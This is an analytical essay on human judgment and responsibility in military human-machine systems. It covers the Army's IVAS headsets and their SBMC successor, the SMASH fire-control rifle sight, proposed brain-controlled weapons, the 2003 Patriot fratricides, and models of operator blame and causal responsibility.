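The Army planned three production versions. It bought the second, which had a better low-light sensor, after the 2022 demonstration, and intended the third to correct the remaining faults.

| Version | Number made | Operational test | Use now |
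|---|---|---|---|
| IVAS 1.0 | About 5,000 | Demonstration in 2022 | In storage |
| IVAS 1.1 | About 5,000 | None | In storage |
| IVAS 1.2 | About 400 prototypes | Planned for April 2025, then cancelled | Stand-ins for the successor |

In August 2024 two infantry squads tried version 1.2 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. The Army wanted to know whether the new shape worked with soldiers' weapons, how well the sensors performed and whether the network could support robots. DOT&E observed parts of the trial, but the Army did not intend it as an operational test. An operational assessment was due in April 2025 to inform the decision on full production.

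The Army cancelled the assessment in April 2025, the same month it agreed to transfer Microsoft's contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. Microsoft had requested the transfer in February. DOT&E reports that the Army also stopped testing and producing IVAS, named the next-generation project Soldier Borne Mission Command and invited companies to propose designs.

DOT&E does not say why the assessment was cancelled. The test might have settled a disagreement between the Army and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) about how good version 1.2 was. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose, for *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*, that version 1.2's reliability and low-light sensor had improved sufficiently but that it was "unaffordable to produce at scale". GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) concludes that version 1.2 did not adequately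 fix the poor low-light performance or the extra weight on the helmet.

GAO also reports that the Army will field none of the headsets it developed, and that the nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions are obsolete. According to GAO, the programme collected soldiers' feedback but did not use it adequately in the design. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the programme's cost at about $1.8 billion.

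But some soldiers have used the equipment outside tests. In August 2025, soldiers told Task & Purpose that they were wearing IVAS headsets on patrols at the US-Mexico border, and the Army later confirmed that soldiers had used version 1.2 prototypes there. Neither account includes measurements of how the headsets affected what soldiers noticed or decided.

### The competing designs for the successor

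The Army awarded the first SBMC contracts in September 2025. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reports awards of $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up. Elbit Systems of America later became the third supplier and planned to deliver and test prototypes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

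Anduril's first design consists of glasses, a small computer, a battery, a controller and a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors. Soldiers fold the bar down over the glasses at night and stow it during the day. The company worked with Meta and Oakley on the glasses, and the full display weighs about 110 grams. But in August 2026 Quay Barnett, the Anduril executive in charge, said of the night setup, "we don't believe that this is the right solution for nighttime use". DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* describes the replacement, which puts a digital screen closer to the eye. Barnett says it will give soldiers a field of view about 70 percent wider than current night-vision systems do and show the same overlays at night as by day.

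A wider view would address one of the main complaints about IVAS. But a fully digital system shows the scene and the overlays on one screen, so a fault in that screen could remove both the overlays and the view the soldier would use to check them. Soldiers can still lift the device or ask a comrade, if there is time.

Anduril has also simplified the controls, partly because soldiers disliked the old buttons. Some functions that used to take 21 clicks now take two. A short press brings up basic information, a long press brings up more, and the soldier can quickly clear the display and return to an ordinary view. This makes the display easier to override, but it helps less when a soldier has no reason to think a mark on it is wrong.

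In early August 2026 members of the 75th Ranger Regiment tested the first design in field-like conditions at Anduril's site in Seattle. Their feedback is not public, because the company was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote them. Anduril had supplied systems in the "low hundreds", but it still owned them and did not count them as formal deliveries. It plans to deliver 170 prototypes of the second design, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. The Army could choose a winner and award a production contract in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

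Rivet's Hard Spec is a pair of ruggedised smart glasses with a small computer that the soldier carries. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army by October 2026. In Defense One's *Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses*, Rivet's founder, Dave Marra, promised that every 45 or 90 days the company would take at least a dozen systems to a unit and stay with the soldiers throughout a mission of up to 72 hours. These trials should reveal problems such as sore necks and flat batteries much sooner than the IVAS programme did, but they will help only if Rivet acts on what it learns.

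Army units are testing SBMC's functions on the leftover IVAS 1.2 headsets. GAO approves of these continuous assessments because the Army can use the results in the new design. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that a House subcommittee's part of the draft defence policy bill calls for a briefing and a GAO report on how the Army is buying the system.

### Better glasses may bring back the laboratory problem

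SBMC may involve much more machine judgment than IVAS did. Marra wants Rivet's system to recognise potential targets on the battlefield, including whether someone is "a good guy, a bad guy". The Congressional Research Service notes that Anduril's Lattice software uses AI to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes Anduril's promise of "superhuman perception and decision-making capabilities". These are statements of intent, and no published test shows how accurately either system classifies people.

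Soldiers were unlikely to trust IVAS too much, since it made many of them feel ill and they preferred their old equipment. If SBMC is light, clear and dependable, they will wear it for longer and have more reason to believe what it shows them. Improving comfort and optics would give soldiers better evidence for their own judgements, but it could also make automation bias more likely.

The headsets also pose a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who gained control of SBMC could make it misidentify people, which might lead soldiers to shoot comrades or civilians. DOT&E found that IVAS 1.0 was vulnerable to cyber and electronic attack, but the details are classified. If a display is hacked, the soldier's judgment may be the last safeguard, so it matters whether soldiers can tell when a label is false.

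### The measurements that are missing

The published reports on all three programmes contain no rate of friend-or-foe errors. DOT&E assessed the issue for an early version of IVAS but put the findings only in the restricted edition of its report. On this issue, the public account of the 2022 demonstration includes only soldiers' complaints. The figures may well exist, but unless they are published, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the headset made soldiers shoot at the wrong people, hold fire against real enemies, or only feel less certain.

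The reports also don't include how often soldiers rejected a wrong cue. IVAS did not label people as hostile, but testers could still have examined a simpler error, such as a map that shows a friendly squad where it was five minutes ago. A soldier who trusts that map might mistake the squad for enemies at its new position.

Hits and speed cannot replace these measurements. If soldiers wearing SBMC engage targets faster in 2027, they may be seeing better or checking less, and their speed alone won't show which.

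The Army could test whether soldiers reject wrong marks during the kind of mission it already runs, using simulated weapons. Suppose 100 soldiers each saw 50 marks over 72 hours, and two of the 50 wrongly pointed to friendly troops or civilians. The display would be 96 percent reliable, which is enough for soldiers to trust it, and the test would produce 200 decisions about wrong marks. If soldiers rejected half of the wrong marks, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each soldier's two decisions would probably be similar. Other soldiers should face the same scenes with the marks switched off, because some would mistake a friend for an enemy even without them.

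DOT&E plans to cover SBMC in future annual reports. It could publish the share of wrong marks that soldiers rejected without revealing how the sensors work, although the Army may object that an enemy could exploit even that figure.

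## Who decides when the machine chooses the moment to fire?

American and British forces have bought a rifle sight with which the soldier picks the target and pulls the trigger, but a computer times the shot. The soldier can still cancel the shot by releasing the trigger. A weapon connected to the soldier's brain could remove that chance by firing before the soldier is aware of seeing a target, though such weapons are publicly known only as proposals. Separating the operator from the weapon doesn't guarantee judgment either. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews working at consoles shot down two friendly aircraft. In the better-documented case, the crew had about a minute to decide.

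### A trigger that does not fire at once

The sight is called SMASH, and the Israeli company Smart Shooter makes it. It mounts on an ordinary rifle and, according to Schogol (2025), in *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*, works as a plain red-dot sight until the soldier turns on its fire control. Wasserbly (2023), *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020) and Lange (2025), in *Drone busting*, between them describe what happens next:

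1. The computer searches the view through the sight and draws a box around a possible target.
2. The soldier holds down a button on the rifle to select a target and releases it to lock on. The computer then tracks the target as it moves.
3. The soldier squeezes the trigger and keeps it squeezed. The rifle does not fire.
4. The sight shows where to aim, allowing for the target's movement, and the soldier lines up the crosshairs.
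5. When the computer predicts a hit, it signals the pistol grip, which lets the soldier's finger complete the trigger pull.

The rifle therefore fires only when three things are true at the same instant:

shot = target locked AND trigger held AND hit predicted

The soldier controls the first two and influences the third by aiming. The computer can hold back a shot, but it cannot fire without a finger on the trigger. An instructor at the US military's counter-drone school at Fort Sill said of the sight, "It calculates, and then it shoots when it's ready to shoot." Another told Lange that the wait can last from a few seconds to two minutes.

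This design lets the soldier cancel the shot until the last instant by releasing the trigger or swinging the rifle away. The soldier can also overrule the computer by unlocking the sight and firing at will.

### What can change while the trigger is held

An ordinary rifle fires a fraction of a second after the soldier decides to shoot, but squeezing the trigger with SMASH lets the computer choose when to fire until the soldier lets go. Suppose a soldier at dusk locks onto a running figure carrying a rifle and squeezes the trigger. Five seconds later the figure stops, drops the rifle and raises both hands. The soldier, who is busy lining up crosshairs, has to notice this and let go. The computer predicts only whether the bullet will hit, and someone standing still is easier to hit than someone running, so the act of surrendering could set off the shot.

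One advantage of the delay, though, is that a SMASH user may have several seconds to reconsider after squeezing the trigger, whereas a soldier who squeezes an ordinary trigger too soon cannot take the shot back. It would take an experiment to find out whether soldiers use that time, and the results Smart Shooter has publicised do not address this.

Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a data sheet for a recent model, reports a test in which standing shooters fired unsupported rifles at moving targets 100 metres away. Trainees and experienced shooters both hit with 80 percent of their first rounds, compared with at most 20 percent with a standard red-dot sight. The sheet does not give the number of shooters or shots. Mönch's *High-Altitude Trials Score 100% Success* relays Smart Shooter's account of a two-day Dutch Army trial in the Austrian mountains, in which shooters hit all 67 drone targets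 at up to 200 metres, using up to three rounds on each. That result is impressive, but it is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 4 percent of targets.

These tests measure hits on targets that nobody had a reason to spare. If a trainee with SMASH shoots as well as an expert, marksmanship matters less, and the soldier's main contribution is choosing the target and knowing when to let go of the trigger.

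By day, SMASH gives the shooter fairly good independent evidence, because the shooter sees the target directly through clear glass, with markers projected onto the glass. In the assisted night mode, the shooter sees low-light video instead, so a poor picture could weaken the shooter's own check when it is needed. The box can also mislead, as wrong arrows did in the headset experiments.

### From drones to people

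The current orders are mostly for shooting down small drones, where few people would object to a computer timing the shot. In March 2026 a Pentagon task force bought 210 of the sights for base defence (U.S. Department of War, *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*). Marines bound for the Middle East were training with them in April (Schogol, *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles*, 2026), and the Army placed a $10.7 million order in May (Schogol, *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, 2026). A further contract with the task force, reported on 1 October, allows orders of up to $150 million (Swagath, *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401*, 2026). The British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers* describes a first order of 225 sights for £4.6 million. Task & Purpose,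 citing the company, also lists Israeli forces and the Indian Navy as users.

But the same sights work against people. The SMASH 3000's stated daytime range is 300 metres for ground targets, three times its range for small drones. Smart Shooter also recommends SMASH for shooting at someone hiding behind a hostage. Once the shooter has pulled the trigger, the computer makes "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". A badly timed shot at a drone misses, but a badly timed shot at a hostage-taker can hit the hostage, and the moment that offers the best chance of hitting the hostage-taker may not be the safest for the hostage. A shooter who leaves the timing to the computer is therefore leaving it part of the moral decision.

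Other designs leave the soldier with even less to do. The U.S. Army describes AimLock as a mount whose motors move the weapon to keep it on the target. A person must still pull the trigger, but the Army says AimLock "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop".

### Firing by thought

A brain–computer interface records electrical activity in the brain and translates it into commands for a device. People have mainly used such interfaces to control artificial limbs. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, considers two ways a soldier with a brain implant might operate an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun.

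In Mode A, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the pattern of brain activity that goes with the imagined movement, and the gun fires. The imagined press replaces the trigger, but the soldier decides to fire as consciously as with any remotely controlled weapon.

Mode B uses a reaction that the soldier does not control. The soldier looks for lawful targets in images of the vehicle's surroundings, which change every 200 to 500 milliseconds. When the soldier's brain recognises a target, it produces a signal about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, before the soldier is aware of recognising it. The computer detects the signal and fires at once. The soldier can leave the system at any time, but cannot stop a particular shot.

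### Is the soldier part of the weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that joined it to check whether new weapons and means of warfare would be lawful. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. It is hard to know what to review in a brain-controlled gun, because the unusual component is the person operating it rather than the gun itself.

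Koecke argues that the soldier does not become a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument and the soldier keeps the freedom to stop. But "means of warfare" is a broader category that includes weapon systems, and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt defines a weapon system to include all the equipment and personnel the weapon needs to function. Unlike a captured rifle, a captured gun that runs on one soldier's brain signals is useless to the enemy without that soldier, whose brain serves as the trigger and, in Mode B, as the targeting computer too. Koecke concludes that the soldier belongs to the weapon system and that the review must cover both together. The soldier also remains a combatant, with a combatant's rights and duties.

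The point about capture is not very convincing. A rifle with a fingerprint lock would also be useless to an enemy, but its owner would not be one of its parts. Koecke's argument is stronger for Mode B, where the soldier's brain sorts targets automatically and the machine acts on the result, than for Mode A, which is close to an unusual trigger.

Even if this objection is right, an Article 36 review still has to cover the operator as well as the weapon. Reviewers look at a weapon in its normal or expected use, and they cannot do that for a brain-controlled gun without assessing how its operator reacts. The same applies to SMASH. Reviewers could establish from the sight alone that it hits what the soldier locked onto, but they would have to assess the sight in use to find out whether soldiers let go of the trigger in time.

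### Why Koecke rejects Mode B

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform shoots a wolf that took one of his goats. A platoon is nearby, and to the soldiers he looks like an enemy. A soldier in Mode A can hesitate and look again, but in Mode B the soldier's first recognition of a gunman could fire the gun.

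First recognitions are also sometimes wrong. Koecke cites a 2017 study of rapidly flashed images in which participants had to engage only the people carrying guns. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 percent, depending on the set-up. That task was much simpler than distinguishing a guerrilla from a goatherd.

Koecke rejects testing as a solution to this. In such a test, the soldier would go through a simulation in Mode B, then review each choice consciously. The idea is that if the two sets of choices nearly always matched, the army could predict that the soldier's reactions would be lawful, and nobody would need to supervise them in battle. Koecke objects that the law requires constant care to spare civilians during operations as well as before them. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious and available precaution.

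Armies might reply that they need the speed. Koecke answers that a prohibition would slow both sides equally, and that an army cannot use a faster pace of battle as an excuse if its own choice of weapon created that pace. The first answer assumes that the enemy obeys the prohibition, so the second is better. Banning Mode B also would not slow fully autonomous weapons, so an army that wanted speed might turn to those instead.

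Koecke therefore requires soldiers to be able to supervise their own reactions, and applies a three-part model by Jonathan Kwik. Soldiers must understand how the system and their reactions work together, be able to choose when to use the system, and be able to adjust it or abort an attack while it is running. Mode B can meet the first two requirements but fails the third, because the brain signal is the earliest detectable sign of the soldier's response, and the command to fire follows before the soldier knows about it. Koecke concludes that nobody can meaningfully control Mode B and that it is unlawful in itself.

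### Would a veto restore control?

This argument is sound for a gun that fires at once, but an engineer could add a cancel button and a one-second pause between the signal and the shot. Two to five new images would appear during that second, so the soldier would be deciding whether to cancel a shot at something no longer on the screen. The engineer would therefore also have to freeze the images at every signal. The soldier would then have one second to look at the image and cancel the shot, which seems to meet Koecke's requirement for a veto.

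It would meet the four conditions less well. A second is probably long enough to see that a "rifle" is a broom, but not to find out about the wolf. The soldier would also have no evidence except the picture that caused the reaction. And if the gun fires unless the soldier objects, a soldier who is tired or distracted in effect approves the shot by doing nothing.

Requiring a conscious "yes" would be safer. The brain signal would then only pick out images that deserve a closer look, and the soldier would decide as in Mode A. Either change, however, gives up most of the speed that Mode B was built for. With the one-second pause, a conscious veto can restore some control, but the gun fires 1.25 to 1.5 seconds after the image appears, instead of within about half a second.

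Brain-controlled weapons appear to be a long way off. Koecke presents both modes as simplified models and accepts that the weapons may never be built. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and Duke University hold a patent on equipment for reading neural signals, and the patent lists weapons as a possible use. Researchers report that China, Russia and France are also working on neural interfaces. Koecke cites a forecast that these interfaces will dominate military systems by the early 2030s. That looks optimistic, because sensors outside the skull pick up much poorer signals than implanted ones, which require surgery on healthy soldiers. However, military research is often secret, so the public record may lag behind it.

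### The Patriot crews had more time and still fired

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its crew watches radar tracks on screens, and the machine neither pushes on their bodies nor fills their field of view. If physical closeness to the machine were the main threat to judgment, these crews' judgment should have been fairly safe.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a symbol on a nearby Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed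 both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and it did not cover how to recognise a false alarm. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

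The computer's classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew also had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their system lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not show. The crew could not use the missing reply as an independent check on the symbol, because it was one of the criteria by which the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

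US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If that is right, the crew did what their superiors had prepared them to do.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Three groups should be a better safeguard than one only if they have different evidence, so their agreement added little if all three relied on the same radar classification. Unlike in the first case, soldiers also violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The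 public summary did not explain how they did so.

### A display built for a different war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The system did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But it operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the nine missiles were mixed in with some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights, and the board found that the Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures were a poor match for those conditions.

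Simple arithmetic shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the system raises an alarm for all nine real missiles and also mistakes a small share of friendly flights for missiles:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Even if the system had correctly identified 99.9 percent of friendly flights, more than four-fifths of its alarms in this war would have been false. The true error rate is not public. The board pointed out that up to 60 Patriot units could each observe many of the flights, which gave millions of chances for a mistake. An operator can't tell how likely an alarm is to be false from the symbol on the screen, which looks the same whether enemy missiles are common or rare.

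The Patriot crews' problems resemble those of people who are much closer to their machines. The crew that shot down the Tornado, like the students who followed a wrong arrow, saw what the machine indicated and could have rejected it, but had little to compare it with. Their training, like that of the pilots on the 737 MAX flights, had not prepared them for the failure they faced. These problems arose without a helmet or a shared control, so physical closeness cannot be the only cause. Even people across a room from a machine can judge poorly when they have little independent evidence and their training rewards quick agreement.

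However, two incidents can't show that tight coupling is harmless. The Patriot crew had a minute, enough time for a radio call that might have saved the Tornado, while a soldier in Mode B would have no time to make one. Tight coupling removes that time, though extra time helps only when the operator has something to check.

That limits what the Defense Science Board's main remedy, more operator involvement and control, could achieve by itself. An operator with more authority who saw the same symbol and had the same silent radio might well have fired at the Tornado. The Royal Air Force inquiry thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace, and the board also wanted air-defence systems to share what they detect. More than twenty years later, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy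 F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

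## Who is responsible for an action the operator could hardly have refused?

Blame usually falls first on the person nearest the machine, even if that person could not have prevented what it did. Holding people responsible for what they could foresee and prevent would be fairer, and would often shift responsibility from the operator to whoever designed, bought or authorised the equipment. This rule gives no clear answer when nobody foresaw the action. Recent proposals for "human command" deal with that case mainly by making a commander or a whole unit answerable.

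Suppose a soldier trains for a week with a motorised rifle mount that steadies the aim, finds it reliable and accepts it for a patrol. Nobody tells the soldier that the mount also tracks moving targets. The soldier fires a burst at a gunman, who runs behind a family. The mount swings the rifle after him before the soldier can release the trigger, and a bullet kills a bystander. The soldier accepted the equipment and pulled the trigger, but did not know about the tracking and had no time to stop it.

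An investigation would probably start with the soldier, because the law often starts with the person operating the equipment. An American aviation regulation, for instance, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. The rule has not changed in decades, and courts have consistently upheld it, even as computers have taken over most of the flying.

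### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. Elish argues that this happens because control has spread to designers, managers and software, while responsibility has stayed with the operator.

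One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. But they were relying on misleading instruments, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

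Certification rules can also shift blame onto the operator. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it disconnects. The autopilot on Air France 447 did not malfunction under its certification rules, so the pilots became the obvious ones to blame. American news coverage focused on them. A typical report did not mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the airspeed probes on that model, though not yet on this aircraft.

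People can blame the operator within days of an accident. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver could face charges. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. It also found that the car's built-in automatic braking had been off while Uber's software was driving.

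Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard of it. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. An operator seems more likely to become a moral crumple zone when an accident becomes public at once and the operator could see that something was wrong.

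Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She argues from a few famous accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. Her account fits the soldier with the rifle mount well, since the soldier was holding the trigger and the mount worked as its engineers had designed it to. It explains why people would blame the soldier too readily, but not how much blame the soldier deserves.

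### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to quantify the gap between an operator's duties and actual influence. They distinguish four meanings of responsibility: role responsibility is a duty that comes with the job, causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to the outcome, legal responsibility is liability, and moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame or praise. Their model measures only causal responsibility.

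It uses entropy, which measures how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The general formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is whatever we want to predict, p(x) is the probability that it takes the value x, and Σ means adding up the terms for every possible value. Douer and Meyer then define the human share as:

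Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action that the person and the machine finally carry out, such as firing or holding fire.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of the scene, where m is the number of features that can be measured.
- Yₐ is the machine's analysis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of the world.
- Yₛ is the action that the machine selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of the final action. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the top of the fraction is the entropy that remains once we know everything the machine measured, concluded and selected.

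The human share is 0 if the machine's output perfectly predicts the action and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all. For a warning system that labels objects and leaves the decision to a person, the formula reduces to H(X/Y)/H(X), where X is now the person's choice and Y is the machine's label.

Suppose an air-defence operator has to deal with 100 radar contacts. The system labels 50 hostile and 50 harmless, and is nearly always right. The operator has full authority to fire or hold fire regardless of the label, but fires at 49 of the contacts labelled hostile and one of those labelled harmless.

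1. The operator fires at 50 contacts out of 100, so without the labels each choice is as hard to predict as a coin toss, and H(X) = 1 bit.
2. With the label, we can predict the choice correctly 98 percent of the time. The remaining entropy is H(X/Y) = −(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02), or about 0.14 bits.
3. The human share is 0.14/1, or 14 percent.

The share changes quickly as the operator departs from the labels more often:

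| Contacts out of 100 on which the operator follows the label | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 98 | 14% |
| 90 | 47% |
| 80 | 72% |
| 50 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in using this number to judge human control. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100 percent, while one who checked every contact against a second radar and found the label right each time would score zero, the same as someone who never looked. The formula measures what a person adds beyond what the machine's output predicts, so a careful check that ends in agreement does not raise the score.

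Douer and Meyer mostly apply the model to ideal operators, who know how good the machine is and use its advice as well as possible. The human share then falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as the person gets better at it. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share drops below 20 percent. The share is higher if the person and the designers value outcomes very differently. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is under 10 percent when the operator and the designers weigh errors alike, but between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold. An operator who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians would therefore rely less on the machine and contribute more.

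The model also gives the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only cancel it. It does so because it leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. This omission is serious when the operator has half a second to act, because they may be unable to cancel an attack even when they know it is wrong.

### Do people sense how much they contribute?

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors and judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on the screen. Defective items tended to have longer rectangles, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the judgment of an automatic system. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified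 69 percent of items correctly and one that classified 87 percent correctly. Douer and Meyer made the rectangles hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the rest.

| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

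The model predicted the students' contribution fairly well except when students with poor information had a good system. They should have followed the system's coloured square almost every time, but they kept relying on their own reading of the rectangles and contributed nearly four times as much as the model predicted. Because a larger human share meant more mistakes in this case, a manager who insisted on "meaningful" involvement would have made the inspection worse.

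This is the reverse of the headset experiment, in which students followed wrong arrows too readily. The inspectors saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every item and had up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle. They also had some evidence of their own every time, even if it was poor.

After using each system, students rated statements such as "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action" on a scale of 1 to 7. Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with these ratings. People therefore had some sense of when they were contributing more or less, unlike the drivers who felt more in control after reacting late. But the correlation shows only that the ratings rose and fell with the predicted share, so people may still have misjudged its size. Soldiers and pilots also rarely learn within seconds whether each decision was right, so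 they may judge their own contribution less accurately.

### A small share does not excuse everyone

Causal contribution differs from moral responsibility. A pharmacist who fills nearly every prescription exactly as written makes a tiny causal contribution by this measure, because the prescription almost perfectly predicts what the patient gets. That does not excuse the pharmacist for handing over a lethal dose without reading the label. The pharmacist's job is to catch the rare error, and an average over thousands of routine cases provides little information about how the pharmacist handled any one error.

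Another way of measuring causal responsibility gives a very different answer. In a model by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's choice made the difference. If the console operator fires at an airliner because of a wrong label, and holding fire would have saved it, N is zero and the operator's responsibility is 1. If a second operator's approval would have been enough to launch the missile anyway, N is one and responsibility falls to one half. The model assesses one known event after the fact, which is what an accident investigator needs. Douer and Meyer reject it for design work because designers need an average over future events.

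Causal responsibility arguably still matters for blame, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not affect. If someone's share is small, that is a reason to ask why. The pharmacist had time, a readable label and the power to refuse, so neglect explains the small share that day. An operator who lacked those things has a much better excuse. The four conditions can distinguish the two cases even when the shares are similarly small.

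The average human share can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating the soldier's control over a particular shot. Over a thousand shots with the rifle mount, the share might be large because the soldier chooses when to fire and roughly where to aim. But in the shot that killed the bystander, the mount made the decisive movement. Citing the high average would lend statistical support to blaming the soldier for that movement, which would make the soldier a moral crumple zone.

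### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Some writers think human control should not be judged by what happens at the moment of action. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. In his example, someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature of the room, even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off automatically.

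Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving such machines, and limit how far it flies and how long it searches. If they know its limits and plan around them, Wood calls it a will-extending system, because it carries out their decision.

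A will-offloading system leads people to hand their judgment to the machine. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst, who approves them. A human authorises every strike, but if the analyst merely defers to the software, no human is meaningfully choosing. By this reasoning, an unsupervised weapon may be under better control than one whose strikes a person approves. Wood adds that not all decision-support software has this effect, which depends largely on design and training.

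The argument's four main premises are that users are competent with the system, can foresee reasonably well what it will do, and act in good faith, and that the system does not learn new behaviour in the field. The soldier with the rifle mount acted in good faith, and the mount learned nothing new. But a week's training that left out the tracking function did not make the soldier competent in the relevant sense, and the soldier could not foresee the movement. The mount was therefore not extending the soldier's will when it followed the gunman.

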